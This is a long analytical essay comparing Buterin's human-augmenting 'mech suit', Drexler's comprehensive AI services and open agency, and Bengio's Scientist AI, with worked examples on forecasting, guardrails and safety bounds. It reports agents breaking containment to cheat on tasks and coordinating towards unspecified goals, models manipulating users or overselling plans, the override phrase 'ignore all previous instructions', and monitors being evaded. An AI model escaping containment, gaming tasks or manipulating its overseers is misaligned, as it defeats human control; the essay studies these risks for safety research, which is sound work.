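Groups make many important decisions, and Buterin said in January 2025 that "distilled" human judgment could do for them what the suit does for an individual. The term comes from AI, where developers train a small, cheap model to imitate a large, expensive one. Buterin would use a prediction market as a cheap imitation of a careful but expensive human procedure, such as a jury or an expert panel, a design he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. Traders bet on what the procedure would decide. Those who move the price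 towards the eventual verdict make money and those who move it away lose money, so in time the prices should come to resemble the verdicts.

Suppose a foundation has 500 grant applications. It trusts a panel of experts to decide which deserve money, but the panel needs a day for each and has only five days. Many AI forecasters first estimate the probability that the panel would approve each application. The foundation then picks five applications at random, and the panel judges them without seeing the forecasts. The foundation pays the forecasters for their accuracy on these five and uses their combined forecasts to decide the other 495.

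The payment rule has to make honesty worthwhile. For each judged application, let a forecaster receive

$1,000 × (1 − (p − y)²)

where p is the probability it stated and y is 1 if the panel says yes and 0 if it says no. If the forecaster believes that the true chance of a yes is q, the squared error it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

It can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when p = q, so it does best by stating what it believes. The lottery makes the expected payment a hundred times smaller but doesn't change the best answer.

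The rule also rewards careful reading. A forecaster that always says 50% loses $250 of the possible $1,000 on each judged application. One that reads carefully and correctly says 90% loses $90 on average, which is $160 less. Since the panel judges only one application in a hundred, careful reading earns an extra $1.60 per application on average. That is too little to pay a human expert, but an AI that can read an application for a few cents would make a profit.

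Human judgment remains the standard because forecasters earn only by agreeing with the panel, and nobody knows beforehand which five applications it will see. Even if the panel's answer is foolish, a forecaster earns the most by predicting it. The resulting copy of the panel's judgment therefore includes its prejudices and can be no better than the panel.

It can also be worse, because an applicant might run a forecaster and have it state 90% for an application that deserves 10%. The expected penalty is 0.8² × $1,000 × 1%, or $6.40, which is small compared with the $50,000 grant the false forecast could win. In a market, other traders could profit by correcting the price, but only if they noticed the error. If someone rigs ten applications, there is about a 90% chance that the lottery will pick none of them. Five verdicts are also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since among a hundred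 forecasters that guess yes or no by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right. The foundation would need many rounds to find out which forecasters to trust.

The forecasters may also all make the same mistakes. In his March 2026 talk, Buterin complained that the world has perhaps twenty leading AI models that "really are more like three". A market full of their copies would produce few independent forecasts. Worse, if forecasters can lobby the experts on the panel or write the summaries they read, they can make their own predictions come true, and the human standard will slowly move towards whatever the AI expects. Even without such interference, if the panel can't tell a good application from a persuasive one, the forecasters will learn to predict which applications are persuasive.

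Buterin still prefers this kind of arrangement to letting AI govern. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes his view that AI becoming the government is dystopian, because it "leads to slop when AI is weak" and makes doom as likely as possible once AI is strong. He thinks the main weakness of democratic groups is a shortage of attention, and in February 2026 he suggested that members of online organisations could have personal AI agents, trained on their past actions, vote for them. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, which promotes a rival system, objects that people should vote for themselves, with cryptography to keep their votes secret. The objection has some force, because a voting agent predicts what its owner would have done in the past, and the owner might have changed their mind. The grant example suggests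 a partial remedy, in which the owner decides a few randomly chosen votes without seeing the agent's answers and then compares the two.

### What the proposal leaves out

The mech suit is a goal with some design hints, and nobody has written a specification for it. Buterin doesn't say how long an AI may work unattended before it stops being a suit, or how much of the result must come from the wearer, so two engineers could follow his advice and build very different things. He told Wiblin that he could be totally wrong about the path and that people should probably explore ten at once. He also gave himself only "medium confidence" in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a November essay against building dangerous AI quickly to stay ahead of rivals.

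The larger gap is that Buterin does not say how to train the model inside the suit. Steering, permissions and confirmation windows all control what happens after training. If the model came out of training with goals its makers never intended, it could influence the wearer's decisions to serve those goals. A confirmation window helps the wearer catch an action that looks wrong, but it does much less against a model that leaves out an option or recommends a slightly worse plan. Checks by a second model would help only if that model did not share the fault.

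### The bird and the aeroplane

Wiblin doubted that merging could work even with a well-behaved model. He thought it would probably come too late, since dangerous AGI might arrive within five or ten years and brain-computer links would take longer. He also doubted that a human brain would be of any use inside a superintelligent system. He expected it to slow the system down, as a bird would slow down an aircraft built around it. The same competition that pushes companies and countries to adopt AI would push them to drop the human, unless somebody could ban AI without one, which seemed to him "a heavy lift".

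Buterin answered that flying is easy to define and engineers can work on it with hardly any knowledge of society, whereas the success of an intelligence in the world often depends on playing political games. He cited Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved largely to play these games, by deceiving others and seeing through their deceptions. He added that AI developers already build on human intelligence, like engineers building an aeroplane around a bird, because they train their models on terabytes of text and video that people made.

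The second half of this reply shows only that human material is useful for building AI. Engineers could learn from that material and still build systems that leave humans out. The point about politics is stronger for now, although a model trained on human writing also learns how people persuade and deceive each other. Buterin conceded that even if he was right in the short term, competition might later change the answer. He mentioned *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a future of uploaded minds, and feared that minds competing to pay for their own computing might become less and less conscious. He did not address Wiblin's point about timing.

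Buterin wants to keep a human in the loop because he doesn't want people to live as pets. He can't argue that the human would improve a superintelligence's performance, because he defines superintelligence as the point at which a human in the loop adds nothing of value. Wiblin was not so sure that living as a pet would be horrible, since he had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he didn't understand kept him safe and let him play. Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and cited people who have made ten million dollars and still don't retire. Wiblin suspected that the news is full of such people because those who are happy with a quiet family life rarely appear in it. Buterin agreed that it would be interesting to know more about what people want, and wondered how their feelings might change if they faced never having an impact again.

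## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Unlike Buterin, who asks what AI could add to a person, Drexler starts with the work people want done and asks whether any of it needs an independent agent. He circulated his answer as a series of online documents between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to debates among AI safety researchers. He then collected them in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report of about 200 pages.

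Drexler was already known for his work on nanotechnology, where he had come to favour manufacturing with atomic precision over machines that copy themselves. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) that, in both nanotechnology and AI, Drexler replaces a self-reproducing or self-improving system with something more like an industry.

### What counts as a service

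Drexler's services are limited in the results they produce, the resources they use and the time they take. One of his main examples is translation, where the system takes in a text, produces a translation and is then finished. Translating a geology textbook well takes some knowledge of geology, and a superhuman translator might know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person, but this knowledge gives it no reason to do anything else after it delivers the translation.

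The argument that agents will resist being switched off depends on the later rewards they would lose, so the limit on time weakens it. An agent whose task ends at a fixed time gets no rewards after that, so it gains nothing by staying on longer. Until then, the argument still applies. A system with an hour to finish a calculation does better if nobody interrupts it, and better still if it can take over more computers, which is one reason to limit resources as well as time. Rohin Shah's summary of the report also allows for this exception.

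Drexler expected optimisation to strengthen the limits. Suppose developers score a system by

quality of result − cost of computing − cost of side effects

Knowledge or planning that doesn't improve the result still uses resources, so a thorough search for the best score will remove it, just as engineers who design a racing car for speed leave out the passenger seats. The argument assumes that developers build each system's abilities separately. If they can build abilities once and use them for a thousand different tasks, they have much less reason to remove them.

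Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn by working, but an AI developer can gather data from thousands of copies of a system, train a new version centrally, test it and release it as fixed software. He compares such a system to an expert who has taken a drug that blocks new memories but can still solve hard problems. Shah thought this missed the worrying cases, in which a system keeps learning or planning while it works, for example by using external memory.

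### The development loop

Suppose a hospital wants software that finds fractures in X-rays. Researchers first define a search space, the set of systems they will consider, such as all neural networks of a certain design. They choose an objective, perhaps how often the network agrees with a panel of radiologists. An optimisation method then adjusts the network until it scores well. The researchers test it on images from another hospital, release it, watch for mistakes and use what they learn to train the next version.

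Each of these steps is a task that AI might take over. By 2017, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still chose what the programs would search through. Drexler expected that choice to depend on human insight for some time. He imagined further services that would interpret a client's request, ask about anything unclear, suggest an implementation, test it and monitor it in use. He argued that if AI can eventually do any human task, it can eventually automate AI research completely, because AI research consists of human tasks.

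At that point, advances in AI help produce further advances. A better training method improves the service that designs networks, which then finds a better network for the service that invents training methods. One stable system builds another, so no program has to rewrite itself, and developers can test the new system before anything depends on it. Drexler describes the apparent regress of services that build services as "loopy, not infinite".

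This could still go very fast. If the first generation of tools takes a year to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months

for any number of generations. If people add a review that always takes a month, there can never be more than one generation a month. Drexler thought they could mostly stay out of this inner loop, because basic research produces algorithms and components that don't act on the world, and that they should concentrate on the applications. That is a risky place to save time. A training method with a hidden flaw would affect every service that developers built with it, and the people reviewing an application might never look at the method.

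### Agents as products

Drexler accepts agents as one kind of product that AI development can deliver, but thinks the development process doesn't need to be an agent. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent because it chooses its own steering and braking, but its makers develop it, using experience pooled from the whole fleet. Suppose a million cars share a fault that appears only in a rare situation, and the makers correct it in every car after the first accident. Each car's chance of being the one that crashes is then one in a million, whereas a car that learned alone would have to make the mistake itself.

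He also denied that a large collection of services must amount to a single agent. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, anything with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called its utility. A group can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose three services rank designs A, B and C as follows:

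- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Majority voting can rank A over B, B over C and C over A, and no numerical score can produce that result. Drexler welcomed disagreement among services because a client can ask one to look for faults in another's work. He thought collusion would be difficult if the services differed from one another, competed to expose errors and kept no memory of earlier dealings.

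Drexler's argument answers people who think that intelligent parts must add up to a single mind, but it doesn't show that the whole is harmless. A system can do harm without maximising anything, as road traffic does when it jams.

### Designing a vaccine factory

Suppose a health ministry wants a factory that can make 100 million doses of vaccine a year. Drexler would divide the work roughly as human engineers do, rather than give a single agent the goal, a bank account and an internet connection.

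A conversational service asks the officials which vaccines they need, how soon and where. Another turns their answers into technical specifications, such as the temperature of the storage rooms. A third predicts what people would object to and adds requirements that nobody thought to mention, such as keeping waste out of the town's water supply. The officials correct the specifications and sign them.

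Proposing services then generate hundreds of designs, some adapted from a library of earlier ones. Simulators estimate what each would cost and what would happen if a cooling pump failed. Separate critics look for faults, and the ministry never sees most of the designs.

Drexler would leave the final choice among the remaining options to the ministry, not the software. Say one factory costs $200 million and takes 18 months to build, another costs $300 million and takes 12 months, and a third costs $320 million and takes 14 months. The software can drop the third because it is more expensive and slower than the second. The ministry then has to decide whether getting vaccine six months sooner is worth another $100 million.

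The services that build the factory then receive separate tasks, each with a budget and a deadline. One orders the steel, another schedules the contractors and a third programs the machines that fill the vials. Inspectors decide whether the factory may open, and monitoring services report faults to the designers of the next factory. Drexler notes that law and regulation already require human oversight in much of biomedicine, so a system that tried to avoid oversight would be failing at its task.

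The way developers score the proposing services can affect whether those services learn to oversell their plans. Let V be the value of a plan if the ministry carries it out, and p the probability that the ministry accepts it after reading the description. If developers reward actual results, the expected score is p × V. A plan worth 10 with a sober description that persuades the ministry half the time scores 5 on average. A plan worth 6 with a flattering description that persuades it 95% of the time scores 5.7, so training favours the worse plan. Drexler would score V alone, assuming the ministry has already said yes, which removes the reward for flattery.

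Somebody still has to estimate V. If a simulator does it, the proposing services may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and the critics will have to notice when they do. Competition for clients may also reintroduce p, because a company that sells planning services earns more when clients accept its plans. Drexler conceded that such competition could favour advice that is appealing but harmful.

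### Language models and open agency

OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler published the report. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could soon translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. In 2023 he wrote that these models were unlike anything he had anticipated, although he thought his general framework had held up well. Developers could still adapt a general model to a narrow role with a prompt or further training.

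Drexler had argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, because its builders would have to put every ability into one system. Language models had made that much less of an obstacle, and he now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He still believed that services left little reason to build them, and still expected, as he had in 2019, that people would probably do so anyway.

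*The open agency model* presents Drexler's revised design. Language models produce many different outputs on request, most of which go unused, and Drexler proposes to organise important work around this. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among the results. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, with schedules, budgets and accountability. Drexler describes the usual picture as a single powerful agent whose goals and plans are internal and may be secret. In an open agency, the goals are given in a prompt, the plans have to be written out so that other systems can follow them, and people can reject a plan that is badly explained.

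The design specifies roles but not which systems fill them. One large model could fill every role, which makes an open agency much easier to build than the collection of specialists in the 2019 report. But a critic with the same training as the proposer may miss the same problems.

A reader of *The open agency model* questioned how much control people gain by choosing between plans, and measured it in bits, as Ashby had measured selection. Picking one plan out of four billion conveys

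log₂(4 × 10⁹) ≈ 32 bits

while a page of text takes up more than 10,000. Nobody could read four billion plans. A ministry that picks one of four designs supplies two bits and leaves the rest to the software. The reader suggested having people compare two drafts at a time and sending the models back to revise, so that each comparison adds another bit. In the factory example, the ministry probably has more influence when it corrects the specification than when it makes the final choice.

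Another reader pointed out that a readable plan can still be deceptive, so researchers would also need to examine what happened inside the model while it wrote the plan. The same reader saw no reason why developers couldn't give a single agent deadlines and budgets. That seems right, so the case for an open agency depends mainly on separating the roles.

In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler argues that biological evolution is a poor guide to what AI systems will be like. Evolution removes organisms that fail, whereas training continuously adjusts a model. AI developers also borrow each other's inventions, but bats can't acquire the wings of birds. He describes the usual result of AI development as "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone prompts it or gives it a role. Part of Bengio's worry still applies, because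 a model with no goals between tasks may pursue a task by means that nobody intended.

### Whether the work can be divided

Ngo thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

His example was the essay he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas through reading and conversation. He drew on it in nearly every sentence, and it changed as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He doubted that people could specify what each module should do and how it should communicate with the others, because nobody understands thinking well enough to divide it up efficiently. He didn't object to modules themselves, but he expected systems that learned their own internal divisions to outcompete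 ones divided up by people. He added that if developers call those learned parts services, then the lobes of the brain are services too.

Ngo also asked what would coordinate the services. At the vaccine factory, something has to decide whether a late delivery of steel justifies redesigning the roof. An overseer that can make such decisions for any project needs a broad understanding of the world and must follow each plan for as long as the plan takes. If training gives the overseer goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, and thought the question would then be whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

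Drexler replied to this kind of argument in an exchange with Shah. He said a single agent seems more integrated and efficient only because its workings are hidden. The agent still has to interpret images, make plans and check them. He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that human engineers will divide the work better than training does, and that was Ngo's point.

Shah separated two questions that the dispute tends to conflate: whether advanced systems will be modular or tightly integrated, and whether the integrated ones will have long-term goals. He mostly agreed with Ngo on the first question. He expected modular systems to come first and integrated ones to replace them, task by task, as computing power and data increased. Training a whole system at once on the final result had already outperformed hand-designed structure in computer vision and language. He was closer to Drexler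 on the second question, and thought it reasonable to expect that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search widely for long-term plans. He still worried that training might produce a component with its own goals.

Drexler also hoped that people would use very capable services to build strong defences before anyone built a dangerous agent. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai doubted that there would be time, since someone could assemble an agent from the services as soon as they existed. Dai was also concerned that the protective services could easily come last. A service that designs a new technology can learn from plenty of technical data, but one that predicts how the technology will disrupt society has few past cases to learn from and may need much more general reasoning.

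Ngo thought safety researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first. He illustrated this with made-up figures, in which cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. His advice depends on his belief that people will eventually build unified agents and that these are much more dangerous than services.

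### Old problems in a new place

Jan Kulveit suspected that Drexler's model relocates many of the familiar problems of AI safety. In his *Box inversion hypothesis*, he suggests that problems inside a single AI, which people traditionally imagine shut in a box, reappear outside the box among many interacting systems. The name comes from a geometrical operation that turns a plane inside out around a circle, so that points near the centre end up far outside.

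He matches several concerns about single agents with counterparts in a world of services. Researchers who study single agents worry about "daemons", parts of a system that develop goals of their own. The counterpart is a "moloch", a competitive process that nobody wants and nobody can leave. How an agent divides the world into concepts corresponds to how a catalogue divides work into services. An agent that manipulates its operator corresponds to a service that its users find addictive.

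The last pair shows how short-term services can have a long-term effect. An app might test several versions of itself every day and keep the one that holds users longest. Someone who inspected any single version would find a bounded service doing a bounded task, with no plans beyond the day. But if each day's winner holds users just 0.2% longer than the previous one, after a year they stay about twice as long (1.002³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.07).

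Drexler anticipated much of this. He listed seductive and addictive applications among the risks of his model, and mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. He also expected organisations that use bounded services to keep seeking money and power. He compared such tendencies in a whole system to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light.

Kulveit says the two sets of problems don't correspond exactly, and *Box inversion revisited* still describes the correspondence as proposed. It is useful mainly as a warning that checking each service separately can't establish that a world of services is safe. The remedies carry over less well, since a company can retrain a model that has picked up a bad goal and there is no equivalent for a market. Governments have much more experience regulating markets, though, than anyone has with the goals inside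 a neural network.

### The forecast in late 2026

In late 2026 a few general models do most of the work that Drexler expected many specialised systems to do. The abilities that make a model good at one task also help with many others, and developers can spread the cost of training over all of them. Developers have therefore faced much less pressure to remove unneeded abilities than Drexler predicted, and Ngo and Shah were closer to the truth on this point.

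People use these models in a way that looks more like Drexler's picture. A developer typically starts a session for a particular task, and the model works until it finishes or someone stops it. Its trained parameters usually stay the same during the session, and it improves when the company releases a new version. AI also helps to build AI without any single program rewriting itself, much as Drexler described. People still choose most of the problems, which fits METR's report that its staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

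Developers also run models in teams, where one session may plan the work, several carry it out and another reviews it. The sessions exchange instructions and code that a person can read. This fits Drexler's proposal better than Ngo's argument would suggest, since Ngo expected the most competitive systems to have internal divisions that people couldn't understand. But each session runs on a large opaque network, so people can read only what passes between sessions. And when copies of one model fill every role, the team lacks the variety that Drexler relied on to catch mistakes.

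The incidents that Bengio described in September 2026 are harder to reconcile with Drexler's argument. Drexler had written that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The agents that broke out of containment did so to cheat on their assigned tasks. A narrow objective and a deadline do nothing to prevent that, and may encourage it if cheating is the quickest way to finish. The bounds in Drexler's definition have to include what a system is allowed to access, and something outside the system has to enforce them.

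Bengio also reported agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, which seems to contradict Drexler's view that collusion is fragile. However, Drexler had in mind varied systems that compete to expose one another's errors and don't remember earlier dealings. Copies of one model that share notes on a common task meet hardly any of those conditions.

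## Bengio's Scientist AI

Buterin leaves training the model inside the mech suit to others, and Drexler changes training mainly by narrowing the task. Bengio starts with training, which he blames for the unintended goals of today's agents. He wants to build a system that learns only to explain and predict, and that is not rewarded for what happens after it answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if developers can "bake honesty into AI", they can get safety.

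### Removing goals and limiting actions

Bengio and colleagues set out the first version in February 2025. They argued that an AI system needs all three components of agency (intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances) to pose the dangers that worry them, so removing any one should remove most of the risk of losing control. Because they want Scientist AI to be very intelligent, they remove its goals and limit its actions to stating how probable something is. Either restriction might be enough, but they impose both in case one fails.

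Bengio and his colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, although its makers could have built one that tries to lose. A program that estimates as accurately as it can whether a mole is cancerous has no such preference, because the evidence determines the right estimate. Its makers would give it a preference if they counted missed cancers twice as heavily as false alarms. Most doctors would approve, but Bengio's design keeps even sensible preferences out of the predicting system and puts them in separate code that people can read.

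A system also needs memory to keep track of the goal it is pursuing. The predicting system answers each question without any record of earlier ones.

The 2025 plan had two stages. Researchers would first adapt an existing language model to check what AI agents propose to do. Later they would train a new system from scratch, because an existing model may already have picked up goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues worked out the second stage mathematically. They use "disinterested" to mean that the system has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

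### Recording who said what

If a language model's training data include pages by people who think the Earth is flat, the model learns to write similar pages. Bengio's first step, contextualisation, changes the data so that the system has to explain such pages instead.

Software would rewrite most statements "X" in the raw text as "source S asserted X", with the date and place of publication. The new statement is true even when X is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a true record of what the society wrote in 2025. A greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that a certain person said it. Only direct measurements, the results of running computer code and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

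Hypotheses also keep the plain factual form. Nobody has observed whether X is true, so the system treats X as a hidden cause that may help explain why somebody asserted it. The speaker's motives are another possible cause.

Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. Before the announcement, the chance that it works is 20%. The company would say so 95% of the time if the drug worked and 80% of the time if it didn't, since it has a product to sell. The announcement raises the probability to

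(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23%

An independent laboratory might report success 90% of the time if the drug worked and only 10% of the time if it didn't. The same calculation then gives a 69% chance that the drug works. A model that only imitated the two sources would write equally confident sentences in both cases.

Contextualisation should also keep the system from copying the goals that people express. A story about a robot that begs not to be switched off becomes a record that an author wrote it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio directs research, applies this to a familiar trick for hijacking chatbots. The words "ignore all previous instructions" become a record that somebody wrote them, and the system has never learned to follow instructions.

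### The Predictor and the Explainer

Developers would use the contextualised data to train the Predictor, which they write as Q. It takes a statement y and some conditions x, and gives a probability:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

The right-hand side is the posterior, the probability of y given both the conditions and all the data. The calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability assigned to each theory of the world before any data arrived. In the 2025 version, every extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore starts out 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable, and becomes the more probable of the two only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as likely as the shorter theory does.

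The posterior averages over all theories that remain plausible. Suppose two theories are equally probable and explain the tests on a new solvent equally well, but the solvent has a 40% chance of releasing poisonous fumes under the first theory and no chance under the second. The posterior probability of fumes is then 20%. A model trained in the ordinary way might learn only the second theory and report that the solvent is harmless.

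No computer can check every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues hoped in 2025 to make this easier by having the AI first learn how the world works and then generate practice questions from that knowledge. They compared the problem to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a large network. They acknowledged that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields and had yet to show that the methods would work at a much larger scale.

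More computing power should bring Q closer to the posterior, but not necessarily closer to the truth. If the data are misleading, the posterior will be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers follow from the prior and the data and do not depend on their effects, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken.

A network's immediate answer to a hard question may be unreliable. A second trained model, the Explainer, therefore proposes hidden statements that bear on the question, and Q judges how likely they are. If someone asks whether the drug will pass its next trial, the Explainer might propose that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. Say Q gives this a 60% chance, and expects the drug to pass 70% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. The answer is then

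0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%

The system repeats this with other sets of statements and averages the results. For a mathematical conjecture, the statements could be the steps of a proof sketch. Users can read the statements. Training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions, because the resulting probabilities are inconsistent.

The Explainer is also used during training. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its hidden statements, so Q has to estimate whether the claim is true even in subjects where the data contain hardly any verified facts.

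Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that a system able to outdo humanity on hard problems would have to do original research. In Scientist AI, the Explainer would do much of that research. Ordinary code may also use databases or simulations to help. Bengio and his co-authors require any trained component that chooses these tools to have better predictions as its only objective.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

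LawZero explains the next requirement with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict how the team will do. The player could be right by predicting defeat and then losing on purpose.

Suppose the honest forecast is a 60% chance of winning, and a trainer scores forecasts after the match by their squared error. The expected error of the honest forecast is

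0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

A player who forecasts a 0% chance of winning and then loses on purpose has a forecast error of zero. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true would therefore favour deliberately losing.

Consequence-invariance is the rule that training may never reward a Predictor for the effects its outputs have on the world. The score depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset, so the Predictor can't raise it by influencing events. This also answers Yudkowsky's case of the patient who dies after hearing that death is certain, since training gives no credit for making the prediction true.

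The rule covers selection as well as rewards, so developers may not keep one saved version of the Predictor over another because its forecasts turned out better in use. They may record what happened and add it to a larger dataset for a later training run. A company would find this rule difficult to follow, because withdrawing a version that customers disliked would also be choosing between versions by their consequences.

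If asked, the Predictor can still estimate what its answers would cause. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, compares the Predictor to the laws of physics, which describe how an apple falls without any preference about who is sleeping under the tree.

The mathematical definition uses symmetry. A Predictor can steer events even if all its forecasts are accurate. For example, suppose a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals whatever forecast the Predictor publishes, within limits of 25% and 75%. If the Predictor forecast a 75% chance of moving up whenever the number was below 5, and 25% whenever it was above, it would drive the number towards 5 and every forecast would still be accurate.

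Swapping up and down everywhere gives a mirror-image world that the prior treats as equally likely, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the two worlds alike. If it forecasts 75% up at 3, it must forecast 75% down at −3. Steering towards 5 requires forecasting up in both places, so the rule excludes it. The rule doesn't exclude steering towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided mistakes.

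Some honest forecasts will change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, and a 95% chance if the forecast frightens its customers into withdrawing their money. Either number would be accurate once published. In Bengio's design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each number, as if someone outside had chosen it, and no training signal flows back from those effects. A separate program then chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. Somebody still has to decide what happens to the bank, but that decision is in code that people can audit rather than inside the network. Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. For example, a warning of heavy traffic may keep drivers at home. The program then picks the number that comes closest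 to being accurate.

### Withholding a dangerous answer

An honest answer can also help someone do harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before the scaffold (the ordinary program code around the Predictor) releases this number, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some harm on the designers' list would be if the user saw the answer and if they didn't. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause such harm, so the guardrail withholds the answer and the user sees only "noprediction".

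In the 2026 paper, the guardrail compares log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the added risk is

log-odds of harm with the answer − log-odds of harm without it

If the chance of harm were 30% with the toxin answer and 1% without it, the added risk would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75. The guardrail withholds any answer whose added risk reaches a set threshold. This measure is especially sensitive to small increases in the risk of rare disasters. Raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69, while raising it from 30% to 35% adds only 0.23.

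Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and each answer adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, so the guardrail releases every answer. If the probability of harm starts at one in 10,000 and the additions simply sum, a hundred answers raise it to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk over the whole period of use, but they leave open how to divide that total among individual answers.

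The comparison also assumes that staying silent is safe. An autopilot can't just stop flying, so where the guardrail checks actions, designers need a safe fallback for when it blocks one. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a program proposes installing a software patch, and the guardrail permits it only if the predicted harm is low enough. The 2025 paper adds that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because a more capable AI could find harmful actions that the guardrail rates as safe.

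### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, and a real Predictor will only approximate the posterior. Training might produce one that underestimates harm in the cases that matter. The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds how likely this is.

Designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than the total limit, compared with never answering at all. The theorem says that at every step of training

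probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when all the Predictors the network could become are sorted into narrow bands by loss. The loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior, and is zero only for a perfect match. In calculating each fraction, Predictors are weighted by how likely they are to come up when developers set the network's starting values at random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band.

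Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are three bands, in which one, three and two Predictors per billion are dangerous. R_shell is then three in a billion. If training can multiply the fraction in any band by at most 1,000, C_bad is 1,000 and the bound is

1,000 × 3 in a billion = 3 in a million

The limit holds whichever band the finished Predictor ends up in. The bands are there because training is supposed to make accurate Predictors far more common than they were at the start. Only favouring the dangerous members of a band counts towards C_bad, not moving from a high-loss band to a low-loss one.

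The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on the assumptions about the two factors. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. If C_bad were a billion instead of 1,000, the bound in the example would be 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them, or 10,000 replies in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be

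0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters a great deal, because a neural network uses the same internal parts to answer many questions, so one fault can cause thousands of related mistakes. If one Predictor in a million had a fault that made it overlook emotional harm everywhere, about one in a million would be dangerous, however many separate mistakes the harm required. The paper replies that a systematic misunderstanding would clash with other things the Predictor has learned, such as paraphrases and contradictions, and that training would penalise the clash. That seems likely for a crude fault but less certain for a subtle one.

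The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. Nothing in the training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, because they share some feature that it favours for other reasons. Accidents of this kind do happen, as in goal misgeneralisation. Bengio and his co-authors suggest comparing Predictors with similar losses to see whether anything the training responds to also predicts which ones are dangerous.

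The argument also assumes that the perfect posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use. A simpler result in the paper relies on this assumption but not on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its behaviour approaches safe behaviour too. But this result gives little assurance about a Predictor whose developers had to stop training earlier.

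Experiments could more easily refute a claim that R_shell is tiny than confirm it. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones within a narrow band, and finding several would refute the claim. But if they tested 1,000 randomly drawn Predictors and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in 1,000 are dangerous, which is a much weaker bound than three in a billion.

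### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

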